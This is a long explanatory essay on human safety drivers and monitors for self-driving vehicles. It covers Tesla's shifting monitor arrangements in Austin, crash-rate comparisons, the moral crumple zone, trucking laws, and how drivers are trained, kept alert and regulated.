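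The pseudonymous newsletter writer Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues that the robotaxis' crashes have since grown faster than their mileage. The federal reports don't include a fleet's mileage, so any crash rate depends on Tesla's own figures or estimates based on them. A rising rate also doesn't prove that the cars or their monitors have become worse. Motorhead notes that, over about a year, city driving rose from 36% to 42% of the miles Tesla's customers drove with its driver-assistance software. City streets are more complex, so this change alone could increase crashes per mile, as could a robotaxi service's expansion into busier areas.

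Comparisons with human drivers are even less reliable. Google's cars had one accident every 47,148 miles in 2014 and 2015, while California's highway patrol recorded one every 2.07 million miles for ordinary traffic. On those figures, Google's cars crashed 44 times as often as ordinary ones. But other drivers were at fault in all of Google's accidents in that period. Google also had to report every crash on any road, however minor, while the highway patrol's figures covered only certain roads. Schwall and colleagues cite a federal estimate that people don't report 60% of damage-only crashes to the police. A claim that Tesla's robotaxis crash more often than people do needs a human benchmark that includes equally minor crashes on similar streets.

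Even a reliable crash rate wouldn't show whether the monitors were useful, because the crashes they prevent never appear in the federal data. Suppose a fleet would have had 20 crashes without monitors, and the monitors prevented 12. The public would see eight crashes, but a fleet with better software and useless monitors could also have eight.

A high crash rate would show that the car and monitor together weren't safe enough, and their combined safety is what matters most to other road users. To measure the monitors' contribution, Tesla would have to simulate what would have happened if they hadn't intervened, as Waymo did for its drivers.

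Waymo's results give some reason to expect that a monitor who can only stop the car would prevent fewer crashes than one who can also steer. In at least four of the five most serious simulated collisions, the software was already braking hard or had begun to brake before the impact. Pressing a stop button at that point would have made little difference. To avoid these collisions, a person would have had to act before the software did or steer out of the way, and a monitor with only a stop button cannot steer.

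## When does a safety driver serve to reassure rather than protect?

A person on board mainly provides reassurance if they can do little about the failures others expect them to prevent. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, is a good test case because Tesla kept changing where its employees sat. They started in the passenger seat in June 2025 and moved to the driver's seat for some trips that September. In January 2026, they apparently followed a few robotaxis in other cars.

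### What a monitor in the passenger seat could do

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin opened with about ten Model Y cars, each with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Most of the invited riders were prominent online supporters of the company. S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors* (2025) noted that the monitors' role "remains unclear".

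A safety monitor in the passenger seat sees the road about as well as a driver does but has much less control. The Autopian's *Why Are Tesla Robotaxi Safety Drivers Sitting In The Wrong Seat?* judged from photographs that a monitor could probably grab the wheel but could not quickly reach the pedals. The monitors also kept a hand on the door release, which observers suspected was an emergency stop. That is plausible because, according to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), the car switches off its automation and parks when a door opens.

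Sometimes stopping was the right response. In launch week, a UPS driver suddenly stopped and reversed, and the monitor pressed a "stop in lane" button because the robotaxi didn't seem to have detected this, according to EVwire (2025). In July, a monitor stopped a robotaxi at a railway crossing as a train approached. The passenger, Joe Tegtmeyer, said the car "did not see that" (Hetzner, 2025, *‘Elon is gambling’*).

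On other rides a stop button was little use. Fortune (2025) described a launch-week video in which a robotaxi hesitated at a junction, entered a lane for oncoming traffic and crossed a double yellow line. The monitor let it carry on, and stopping would have left the car in the wrong lane. Another robotaxi got stuck while trying to turn left, and its monitor had to get out in traffic and move to the driver's seat, according to Electrek's *Awkward Tesla Robotaxi incident proves they are putting optics over safety*.

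The railway crossing incident suggests that the monitors did more than reassure. If Tegtmeyer's account is right, the monitor noticed the danger, had time to act, could avert it by stopping the car, and felt free to do so. The car might still have braked late by itself, and only a simulation like Waymo's could show whether it would have.

The robotaxis probably needed help fairly often. Hetzner cites a volunteer project in which Tesla owners using the company's driver-assistance software recorded a critical disengagement about every 340 miles. At that rate, ten robotaxis each driving 100 miles a day would together have needed help about three times a day. The estimate is rough because the owners decided for themselves what to record, but a car with a rate anywhere near that needs a human who can intervene.

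### Why Tesla chose that seat

Critics accept that the cars needed supervision but object to where the supervisor sat. The Autopian calls the choice "pure theater", and Electrek sees no reason for it other than optics. An employee in the driver's seat could have done everything the monitor did and also steered. But Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had insisted since January 2025 that the service wouldn't have safety drivers, according to Fortune, and using one would have visibly broken that promise.

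Tesla's practice in California supports the critics. The company isn't allowed to offer the public autonomous taxi rides there, so its ride-hailing cars have an employee in the driver's seat. Electrek describes Tesla's services in the two states as virtually the same apart from where the employee sits. If Tesla had chosen the seat for safety, it should have chosen the same one in both states.

Putting the supervisor in the passenger seat could make the car safer, though, because someone who can't easily reach the controls is less likely to cause a crash with them. Waymo's drivers did so when one hit a motorcyclist and another apparently fell asleep on the accelerator. The Russian company Yandex also put its supervisors in the passenger seat in 2020, but only after a period with them in the driver's seat. That order makes sense because bad takeovers can do more harm than good ones prevent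 only once the car rarely needs help. Tesla started with supervisors in the passenger seat of cars that probably needed help often, so appearance better explains its choice.

### The driver's seat on motorways

On September 1, 2025, Tesla extended the Austin service to highways and moved the monitors to the driver's seat for those trips. Tesla called this "a self-imposed cautious first step", according to Teslarati's *Tesla explains why Robotaxis now have safety monitors in the driver’s seat*. The safety case for the move is strong, because a car at 65 mph covers 29 metres every second, and stopping in its lane puts it in the path of the traffic behind it.

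Tesla's own explanation for moving monitors to the driver's seat fits better than the motive suggested by Electrek's *Tesla moves 'Robotaxi' safety monitor from passenger to driver's seat*, which was to avoid a Texas law on driverless vehicles. The law, Senate Bill 2807, took effect on the day of the move, and a car with a supervisor at the wheel could count as driver assistance and avoid its requirements. But the law would have applied on city streets too, where the monitors stayed in the passenger seat, and Teslarati dates the start of the law's authorisation scheme to May 2026. Tesla's explanation implies that the company considered the driver's seat safer, at least at high speed.

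### Following in another car

On January 22, 2026, Musk announced robotaxi rides in Austin "with no safety monitor in the car". Tesla's head of AI wrote that this applied to "a few" vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). A video posted by Tegtmeyer showed two of these robotaxis, each with a black Tesla close behind. Hurd (2026) pointed out in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* that Musk's wording was literally true.

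Electrek's *Tesla didn't remove the Robotaxi 'safety monitor'* assumed that people in the following cars were ready to intervene. The video doesn't show how they could have done so. They couldn't reach the robotaxi's pedals or wheel, so they would have needed a way to send it a command. At 35 mph, a car two seconds behind is 31 metres back, and the robotaxi blocks part of the view ahead. Often, someone following would not realise that a pedestrian had stepped out until the robotaxi braked, or at all if it didn't.

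A commenter on Electrek's article added that if the following car was also driving itself, anyone alone in it would have to supervise two cars, and if both ran the same software, they might make the same mistake at the same moment.

The occupants of a following car can help after something has gone wrong by shielding a stopped robotaxi from traffic, driving it away or looking after its passengers, but they don't prevent the first collision.

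The arrangement may have been very brief. According to Teslarati, Musk told investors on January 28 that the unsupervised robotaxis had no following cars "as of yesterday". Electrek disputed the impression this gave, because independent analysis suggested the driverless cars had disappeared from the service within days of the announcement.

| Where the employee sat | What they could see | What they could do | Conditions most in doubt |
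|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger seat (June 2025) | The road ahead | Stop the car, and perhaps grab the wheel | Controls |
| Driver's seat on highway trips (September 2025) | The road ahead and the mirrors | Steer, brake and accelerate | Noticing the problem |
| Following car (January 2026) | The back of the robotaxi and part of the road | Unclear; at most send it a command | Noticing, time and controls |

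The remaining condition, authority, depends on what Tesla told its employees about when to step in. The monitor who let a car continue in the wrong lane may have been following instructions, using good judgement or reacting too slowly.

### An empty seat is also a display

An empty driver's seat can also be safety theatre, because it suggests that the car is good enough to drive alone, and people may believe this without seeing any crash data. Electrek reported that Tesla's shares rose more than 4% on the day of Musk's announcement, with most of the rise coming after it. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors had an interest in which seats were empty.

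Little information was available about how many of Tesla's robotaxis ran without a safety monitor. Musk said that Tesla had 500 robotaxis across Austin and the San Francisco area, but Fortune (2026) found it unclear how many rides had taken place without a monitor. Later, eWeek's *Not So Autonomous* reported that most of the roughly 50 robotaxis in Austin still had a monitor in the passenger seat. The whole Austin fleet did not appear to be running without monitors until August, according to Bonk (2026) in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

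People may still be involved when every seat is empty. Tesla told Senator Ed Markey that its remote operators can drive a car directly as a last resort, according to Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes*. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies Markey questioned disclosed how often their remote staff help the cars. Waymo did say that about 70 people were on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis. One person for every 43 cars is too few to watch each car continuously, so Waymo's cars must do most of their driving unsupervised. Without similar figures from Tesla, we can't tell from the empty seat alone how independent its cars are.

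### Does a human on board change people's minds?

Surveys suggest that having a safety driver on board reassures passengers. Dong, DiScenna and Guerra (2019), in *Transit User Perceptions of Driverless Buses*, asked public transport users in the Philadelphia area to choose between hypothetical bus services. They estimated that about two-thirds would ride a driverless bus with an employee on board, but only 13% would ride one without.

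The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, asked American adults in 2020 what would make them feel safer in a self-driving car. A human backup driver would reassure 69% of them, and knowing that the car had passed rigorous testing would reassure 47%. A company may therefore gain more trust by hiring a backup driver than by proving that the car is safe.

Both surveys were about imagined journeys, and people often get used to things that worry them in advance. Waymo has since provided millions of rides with nobody at the wheel. Its passengers chose to ride, so they don't represent the public, but there are enough of them to suggest that many people don't need a human on board once a service is familiar.

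Some people feel safer without a driver in the car. Jessie Wolinsky, who is legally blind, told California regulators in 2023 that she could ride in a Waymo without fear of a driver harassing or assaulting her, according to Hetzner.

There is less evidence on whether seeing a driver changes what other road users do. For *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher and colleagues (2016) disguised a driver as a car seat and studied 67 people who encountered the car. Participants reported seeing no driver, yet dealt with the car smoothly except when it moved into a crossing just as they were about to step out. This small study suggests that pedestrians pay more attention to how a car moves than to who is in it. If so, a useless safety driver may do more harm by persuading officials and passengers to accept an unsafe car than by encouraging pedestrians to take risks.

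### Laws that require a human in the truck

The strongest demands for a human on board concern heavy trucks. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained human safety operator in autonomous trucks weighing more than about 10,000 pounds, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

In April 2026 the state instead opened its roads to tests of heavy autonomous trucks. Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies to get permits, according to *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026). The new rules also let companies apply to test and deploy heavy trucks with nobody on board. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sued over the rules on August 5, as the R Street Institute (2026) reported in *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it*.

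Safety is only one of the reasons people give for requiring a human in the truck. Critics say driverless trucks are dangerous and will replace workers, and the public is also wary of them, according to Jenkins (2026) in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) reports the union's claim that the new rules could eventually put about 400,000 people out of work. The industry replies that driverless trucks would save lives and ease a shortage of drivers. R Street, which favours free markets, calls the union's position obstructionist.

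Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim, but a law can achieve it whether or not the person in the cab prevents crashes. A law meant to improve safety has to ensure that the person can help prevent them. This is hard on long motorway journeys, because the person has many uneventful hours in which to lose attention and a loaded truck takes longer to stop than a car.

A driver at the controls adds less safety as the truck's errors become rarer, and requiring one delays any safety benefit from trucks that drive better than people. As the trucks improved, the case for a permanent requirement would therefore depend more on arguments about jobs and public confidence.

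A person on board can still do useful work after a truck stops. For example, federal rules require truck drivers to set out warning devices within ten minutes of stopping on a highway. Aurora has argued that flashing lights on the cab could do the same job.

Garner-Bunch (2026), in *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*, reported in October that the federal government was setting out a clearer path for driverless trucks to move beyond limited deployments. Until there are federal rules, each state can decide whether someone has to be in the cab.

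### The moral crumple zone

A person can be blamed for a crash they couldn't prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that collapses in a collision to protect the occupants. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may take the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

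Elish bases the argument on accidents and how the press covered them. In one, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control room light showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close. The valve was stuck open, and the light misled the operators, who later took much of the blame. In another, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. In Elish's view, automation had changed who was in control, but people's ideas about who was responsible hadn't caught up.

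Experimental evidence supports part of this. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave people hypothetical cases in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control of it. When only one of them had made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one. When both had, people put less of the blame on the machine. A safety driver who misses a silent failure fits the second case, because the car and the driver have both made mistakes.

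Other experiments have found the opposite. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, Liu and Du (2022) found that people judged a crash more harshly when the automation caused it than when the human did. People therefore don't always excuse the automation, and the result probably depends on whether the story includes a human mistake for them to focus on.

Having a safety driver doesn't always protect a company from the consequences of a crash. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez after the Tempe crash, but Uber stopped its tests, settled with Herzberg's family and later sold its self-driving division. When a driverless car from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, there was no safety driver to blame. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its chief executive resigned. The comparison is imperfect because regulators also accused Cruise of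 withholding information, but it fits Elish's idea that a human on board can draw blame away from the company.

The idea can also excuse too much, because a person with limited control still has some. Vasquez had a wheel, a brake and probably enough time to react, but she spent a third of the trip looking down. A Tesla monitor with only a stop button would fit Elish's description better. If the robotaxi swerved into another car, people might well ask why the monitor hadn't prevented it, even though stopping wouldn't have helped. Blame should depend on what the person could see and do, so a company that provides only a stop button should take responsibility for crashes that stopping could not prevent.

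### When reassurance is worth having

Schneier's defence of security theatre applies to safety drivers when the car is safer than people believe. If a nervous passenger would otherwise drive home tired, a safety driver who persuades them to take a safe robotaxi reduces the risk of a crash without touching the controls.

An attendant can also be useful without supervising the driving. London's Docklands Light Railway has run automated trains since 1987 with a staff member on board who helps passengers and can drive the train if necessary. The arrangement works whether or not passengers believe this person is watching the track. A robotaxi attendant could help a wheelchair user board, reassure someone after a sudden stop or explain to the police what happened.

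It isn't clear that Tesla used its monitors to reassure people. Teslarati reported that the monitors didn't interact with passengers, and Tesla's August 2025 guide for emergency crews doesn't mention them. Its instructions are to speak to remote support through the car's two-way speaker and wait for a Tesla representative to confirm that the automation is off. If the car has to be moved and Tesla can't move it remotely, a firefighter can show a badge to a camera and ask for access to the controls. An employee in the front seat could have helped with much of this, so the guide was either incomplete or written for a service without monitors.

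Outside help is more important for Tesla's newer Cybercab, because the production version has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla tested it in Austin in June 2026 with a monitor in the passenger seat, according to *Tesla starts testing its production Cybercab without steering wheel or pedals* (The Next Web, 2026). The monitor couldn't have taken over driving from any seat. Leh (2026), in *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches*, reports that the car began carrying passengers in September and that Austin's emergency crews have trained on it.

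Passengers now have some of the monitor's power. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* describes an emergency Stop button that signals the car to pull over immediately and connects the rider to support. A monitor with a similar button adds training and a duty to watch the road. If a company doesn't ensure that the monitor is watching, it has little safety reason to prefer an employee with a button to a passenger with one.

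### When reassurance becomes deceptive

Reassurance becomes deceptive when a company lets people rely on a belief about the human in the vehicle that it knows is false. One way to check is to ask whether passengers would still ride, or a regulator would still grant permission, if they knew exactly what the person could do. Aurora passes this test for the observer it moved to the front of its trucks, because it said openly that the observer would not operate them.

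Tesla's service in 2025 is a harder case. Anyone could see that the monitor was in the passenger seat, and most early riders knew a lot about the cars. But the title "safety monitor" suggests protection, and passengers had little information about what kind. A sentence in the app could have explained that the employee could stop the car but might not be able to steer it. The January announcement was more misleading. Most people who hear that a car has no monitor inside will assume that nobody is following it, and Tesla should have known this.

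Disclosure in an app doesn't protect a cyclist in the next lane, who never agreed to the ride. Regulators have to protect such people, so it matters most that regulators aren't reassured by the mere presence of a human, as Arizona's were before the Tempe crash. A regulator that accepts a human in place of evidence about the car should ask for evidence that this person can notice a failure in time and has the controls and authority to correct it.

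## How should safety drivers be trained, monitored and supported?

A company should first decide what its safety drivers are for, because each job needs different preparation. If drivers mainly answer takeover requests, the company has to test whether the alerts come early enough, and drivers have to rehearse handovers. If they mainly catch errors that the car doesn't detect, the company has to keep them attentive and measure their attention. If someone is on board mainly to reassure passengers, the company should say so and not count that person as a safeguard in its safety case.

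Most test programmes depend on drivers to catch the car's errors without an alert. This is the hardest job to check, because until the car makes a mistake, its logs look the same whether or not the driver is paying attention.

### Selection and training

*AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), published by an industry group called the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, recommends choosing people with at least three years' driving experience and no serious traffic violations in the past three years. They should like new technology without being "naively confident" in it. Training starts in a classroom and moves to a closed course, where trainees have to take over in situations the car can't handle. They must pass a written test and a closed-course assessment before going on public roads.

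Safety driver training varies a lot. The drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed in China had trained for a few weeks to months, and one said that about half of their group failed the exams. *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst, 2024) reports on interviews with the six operators and their trainer in a British trial of an automated minibus. The operators trained for less than two days and had to complete at least two laps of the route, but there was no formal test.

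The British operators needed less teaching because they had already driven buses for 4 to 16 years. The trial had no safety incidents or near misses, but twelve weeks of service with one minibus can't show that the training was good enough.

Telling drivers about the car's limits doesn't always prepare them to act, as the Swedish test-track experiments showed. One Chinese driver knew that the radar often missed low obstacles, but found this knowledge hard to use until one such obstacle came as a shock. Drivers can safely experience a shock like this on a closed course. The failure should come without warning, after the car has driven well for a long time, because people tend to handle the first failure worst.

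Training also goes out of date whenever the software changes. The Chinese drivers said engineers usually gave them only a rough idea of what was new. One engineer told a driver that the car was fixed, but it then nearly hit an obstacle. The consortium recommends briefing crews at least daily on updates and known limitations.

*Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (Loba, Graubohm and Maurer, 2024) describes a German research project that went further, approving four prototypes in five stages, starting with manual driving at about 5 km/h. Developers had to sign off their own components, and an outside certification agency reviewed the evidence before a committee approved the next stage. This would be slow for a company that updates its software every week, and the German vehicles never left the test track. But even with a shorter version, someone would check whether each update worked before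 the safety driver tried it.

### Shift limits and breaks

The consortium suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving. It acknowledges that no definitive research exists on shift limits for safety drivers, and points companies to the daily limits for pilots, railway workers and lorry drivers. Those limits are a poor guide to how long a safety driver can stay attentive, because a lorry driver who may legally drive for 11 hours is steering the whole time, while a safety driver is mostly watching.

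Two hours of monitoring is probably too long on a quiet road. Most of the decline in vigilance happens in the first half-hour, and *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) cites earlier studies in which people showed signs of fatigue after as little as 15 minutes of automated driving with nothing else to do.

In 2012 and 2013, Google employees supervised an early self-driving system on motorways after two hours of training, according to *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues. Although they knew the company was monitoring them, some slept at the wheel for extended periods, and all were clearly inattentive at some point. Incautious behaviour occurred in 66% of sessions longer than 30 minutes, compared with 11% of those under 15 minutes.

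Some of that difference arises because a longer session leaves more time for a lapse. If the short sessions averaged 10 minutes and the long ones 45, a constant rate of lapses would produce incautious behaviour in about 41% of the long sessions. Those averages are guesses, but the observed figure of 66% suggests that people also lapsed more often as a session went on.

Professional safety drivers give a more positive account. In China, 24 of the 26 said supervising the car took much more attention than driving it, and few mentioned their attention declining. The British operators tried swapping every hour but went back to two-hour turns within four days, and most would have accepted longer ones. Flower and colleagues suggest longer shifts may be possible on similarly varied routes.

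That suggestion relies on the operators' own accounts, because nobody measured their performance. Favaro and colleagues warn that vigilance can fall well before a person feels sleepy, and Chu and colleagues accept that their drivers may not have wanted to admit lapses. The British operators also had a few minutes' rest after each 12-minute lap of the first route. Three of them reported two to four unplanned takeovers per lap, or one every three to six minutes. Staying alert is much easier in a bus that requires takeovers that often than in a car that requires one a month.

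A cautious company would therefore swap drivers every 20 to 30 minutes on monotonous roads and allow longer turns only if its own measurements showed no decline. It would also have to measure whether half an hour in the passenger seat restores a driver's attention.

### A second crew member

The consortium recommends at least two people in the car during early testing, so the driver can concentrate on safety while the other person helps monitor the systems. SAE adds that two people can keep each other attentive, according to Gardner Business Media's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*.

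These reasons imply different times for removing the second person. If the second person is there to operate a laptop, the company can remove them once the recording is simpler, which was Uber's reasoning before the Tempe crash. If they are there to keep the driver alert, they are most valuable later, when the car rarely fails and little else keeps the driver awake. Recommending two people only for early tests therefore seems backwards, especially since the consortium says vigilance gets harder as failures become rarer.

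The consortium gives no figures for how much a second person helps. The second person usually can't brake, so they have to notice the hazard, warn the driver and wait for the driver to act. This might work for a pedestrian five seconds away, but not for a sudden swerve. If they gave a timely warning of half the failures the driver would otherwise miss, uncorrected failures would halve. But two people deep in conversation may well miss the same hazard.

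By the second stage of the British trial, most of the operators felt able to work alone, and the bus company let them choose whether to do so. This isn't a good way to decide, because an operator who has come to trust the bus is poorly placed to judge whether they still need a colleague.

### Cameras that detect inattention

A camera can track the driver's face and sound an alarm when they look away from the road. But a driver can face forward without noticing a cyclist on the left. Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, tried to measure whether drivers looked at the things around them. Seven people played the role of safety driver on a route through Sydney and completed 25 laps between them. The method has five steps:

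1. An infrared camera films the driver, and software estimates how far their head is turned to the left or right.
2. The car's own cameras and laser scanner locate vehicles and pedestrians up to 15 metres ahead and 10 metres to each side.
3. The software compares the two. An object counts fully if it is close to the direction the driver is facing, and half if it is slightly further to the side.
4. The software calculates what share of the vehicles and pedestrians the driver looked at around a busy T-junction.
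5. A clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases without any examples of the right answer, sorts the laps into "regular" and "low" attention.

The algorithm rated drivers' attention as regular on 15 laps and low on 10. On regular laps, drivers typically looked at 30% to 60% of the vehicles. On low-attention laps where nearly everything around them was a vehicle, they looked at no more than 20% of the vehicles. All seven drivers had regular attention on their first lap, but four had low attention on their second, and only two had regular attention on every lap. One driver accounted for five of the ten low-attention laps.

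Gerling Konrad and colleagues attribute the decline to growing confidence in the car, which fits the research on automation complacency. But the drivers may also have been learning the route. The software counted parked cars, and a driver who had passed them ten minutes earlier had less reason to look at them again.

The study had no independent measure of attention to check the ratings against. The algorithm would have divided the laps into two groups even if everyone had been attentive throughout. The researchers treat the expected decline as support for their method, but that reasoning assumes part of what they need to show.

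Two other limitations matter more for test cars. The method uses only the left-right angle of the head, so a driver who keeps looking down, as Vasquez did, may appear to be facing the road. It also checks only whether the driver looked at objects the car had detected, but the driver is most needed when the car has missed something.

A company could still combine the Sydney method with an ordinary eye-tracking camera. The camera would detect a driver looking at a phone, and the Sydney method might detect one who stares straight ahead and never checks the side streets. Neither would show whether a driver who sees a hazard will act. In Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022), Waymo's Francesca Favaro also said that cameras can help but technology alone isn't the solution.

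### Video checks

The consortium says companies should monitor and record their drivers, preferably with a system that warns the driver in real time. A company without such warnings can review the recordings "periodically" instead. "Periodically" is too vague, because Uber's managers looked at videos now and then before the Tempe crash and could have argued that they were following this advice.

A company could check drivers cheaply by having a reviewer look at ten still images from random moments of each shift. If a driver looks down 34% of the time, as Vasquez did, there is a 98% chance that at least one image shows it. Attentive drivers also glance down occasionally, so the company might follow up only when two or more images show the driver looking down. This would flag about 90% of shifts like hers, and 9% of shifts by a driver who looks down 5% of the time.

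Even if all 254 of Uber's Tempe drivers had worked on the same day and each image took five seconds to check, one reviewer would have needed only about three and a half hours. An automated system could do the first pass, but someone would still have to deal with the drivers it flagged.

Such checks matter most for deliberate distraction. Favaro and colleagues say that Waymo's measures mostly address unintended lapses, such as drowsiness. Rest breaks do little to stop a driver who has decided to watch a television show. The consortium's ban on personal devices would prohibit this, but Uber's experience shows that a ban needs regular checks.

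### Planted faults

Video shows where drivers look, but not whether they would catch a failure. A company can only test that by making the car fail on purpose. The consortium rightly says that companies should never do this on public roads, and recommends doing it on closed courses in training and refresher sessions.

The same exercise could measure what share of failures drivers miss. To show a miss rate below one in 50, drivers would have to catch about 150 failures in a row, which could take 1.5 million miles on the road. On a test track, the company could plant one fault at an unpredictable moment in each two-hour session. With 50 drivers, the 150 sessions would take three per driver, or 300 hours in total.

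Planting a fault every few minutes would make testing quicker, but the results would be misleading because people detect frequent targets more reliably. Even one fault per session would probably overstate drivers' performance, since they know that strange things happen on test tracks. Poor results are therefore more useful than good ones. Drivers who miss one fault in ten on the track are unlikely to do better after months of uneventful driving on the road.

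The company should also choose faults that resemble the car's real ones. Having the car fail to slow for a stationary lorry tests whether the driver notices that it isn't braking. This is closer to what went wrong in Tempe than a hard swerve, which tests reflexes.

### Automatic braking and lower speeds

A company can also rely less on the driver's attention by using an automatic braking system, like the one Uber switched off, that can brake when a bored driver misses a hazard. It has to work independently of the system under test, or one fault could disable both. Automatic braking does little to stop a car from drifting into the wrong lane, so the driver still has to watch the steering.

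The driver's controls have to be reliable too. *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), a post on Koopman's blog, recommends that the takeover functions and any emergency stop button meet ISO 26262, the usual safety standard for vehicle electronics. The rest of a test car is unfinished and may not meet that standard.

Lower speeds give the driver more time. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond and then brakes hard needs 80 metres to stop from 45 mph, but only 37 metres from 25 mph. In Tempe, a driver who saw Herzberg as the car left the bend would have had 2.7 seconds to start braking, or 6.0 seconds if the car had been travelling at 25 mph.

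Slow test vehicles also cause problems. The British operators complained about other drivers who followed too closely when the bus seemed slow, and the Chinese safety drivers had to watch for cars behind them because their own cars braked so cautiously. Testing at 25 mph also reveals little about how the car will behave at 45 mph. A low speed limit is probably most useful for new routes and new software, until the safety drivers know what to expect.

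### Pay, pressure and the authority to stop

Drivers also need to be free to brake, and the job can discourage this. The Chinese companies commonly judged drivers on mileage, working hours and accident rate. These metrics don't measure attention, and rewarding mileage gives drivers a reason to keep driving a car they should take off the road.

One safety driver told Chu and colleagues that if you take over just before a crash, you may share the blame for causing it, but if you don't, you have failed to do your job. Drivers also received the penalty points when the car broke traffic laws by itself. Companies could compensate them for the cost but couldn't remove the points, which matter to people who drive for a living. Two-thirds of the drivers thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly.

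Most of these safety drivers had few other job options. One said the job didn't pay very well but covered their needs, and that its insurance and housing fund made it much better than driving for a ride-hailing platform. People in that position probably find it harder to refuse a shift in a car they don't trust.

Safety drivers may also keep quiet about what they notice. One driver didn't mention suspected faults until completely certain, for fear of being wrong in front of engineers. Another had repeatedly reported a problem at the same junction and felt nobody was listening. A safety driver is often the first to see a pattern in the car's mistakes, so a company that makes drivers feel foolish loses some of its earliest warnings.

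The British operators were proud of the work and said they were never bored, whereas one Chinese driver said that after a long time in the job, "I feel as if I've been extinguished". The British operators typically spent only two days a week on the automated bus, and engineers were often on board to answer questions and fixed some of the problems the operators raised. Rotating safety drivers through other work may be one of the simplest remedies for monotony, and it keeps their ordinary driving skills in use.

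Even in the British trial, operators got slightly mixed messages about taking over. They were told to take control if in doubt, but the trainer also liked the bus to stay in autonomous mode as much as possible and encouraged nervous operators to override it less.

As their trust grew, the operators waited longer to intervene. One described the bus mounting the kerb at a roundabout and said they had held off because it usually corrected itself. Another had learned to let it drift until it began to cross the white line. They may have been right about the bus, but waiting leaves less time to react when it doesn't correct itself.

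To give drivers real authority, a company would let them end a test without justifying it first, and would keep the car parked until an engineer had looked into the reason. It would not count early takeovers against them. It could still discipline a driver for using a phone, since that doesn't involve a difficult judgement about when to brake.

### What changed after Tempe

Uber adopted several of these measures after the crash. According to the NTSB's investigation report, the company put a second person back in each car and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. It also removed the one-second pause before emergency braking and left Volvo's automatic braking on while Uber's system was driving. The NTSB thought the second person and the monitoring began to address Uber's poor oversight. Uber sold the division less than three years after the crash, so the reforms never had a long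 trial.

The NTSB (2019) also wanted governments to stop relying on companies to supervise themselves. It made these recommendations:

- NHTSA should require every company testing on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and should check whether the company's plans include adequate monitoring of drivers.
- Arizona should require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive drivers, and have experts evaluate it before granting a permit.
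- The association of state motor-vehicle administrators should encourage other states to do the same.

The NTSB can only make recommendations, and NHTSA chose a voluntary approach. In 2020 it launched AV TEST, a programme for companies to share information about their testing. This made some tests more visible, but a company that didn't monitor its drivers could choose not to take part.

The NTSB's recommendation to Arizona was the most useful, because it would have required evidence before a test began. Uber would have had to explain how it kept a lone driver attentive, and an expert could have asked how often anyone watched the videos.

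### Which rules are binding?

Most of the rules for safety drivers are voluntary. The main American guidance is SAE International's J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020). It incorporates the consortium's advice and recommends that new drivers be paired with experienced ones and that engineers adjust the software during a road test only after a qualified person has judged the risk acceptable. It doesn't cover remote drivers.

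| Rules or guidance | Status | What it covers | Does it measure the driver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3018 | Voluntary | Training, workload, monitoring, incident response | Little on whether drivers reduce risk |
| Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium | Voluntary | Selection, training, breaks, monitoring | Written and closed-course tests |
| SAE J3300/3 | Voluntary | Certification of test drivers' skills | An examination |
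| BSI's PAS 1884 | Guidance | Selection, training, refreshers | Skills tests |
| California's regulations | Binding | Drivers' records and training | No test of attention |
| Waymo's fatigue framework | Company policy | Fatigue prevention, monitoring and mitigation | Alertness during the drive |

In a blog post, Koopman calls J3018 an excellent starting point but "a bit light" on measuring whether the driver reduces risk. The standard seems to be written on the assumption that trained drivers will be effective, but the evidence from Sweden, Tempe and Google's early tests suggests that they may not be.

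SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (July 2026) added a way to certify individual drivers. According to Auto Connected Car News' *Pro Driver Standards from SAE* (2020), all certifications in this series would use objective pass/fail criteria and SAE-certified examiners. This is better than leaving each company to set its own exam. But people are most alert during an exam, so passing shows that a driver has the skills, not that they will use them in the second hour of a dull shift.

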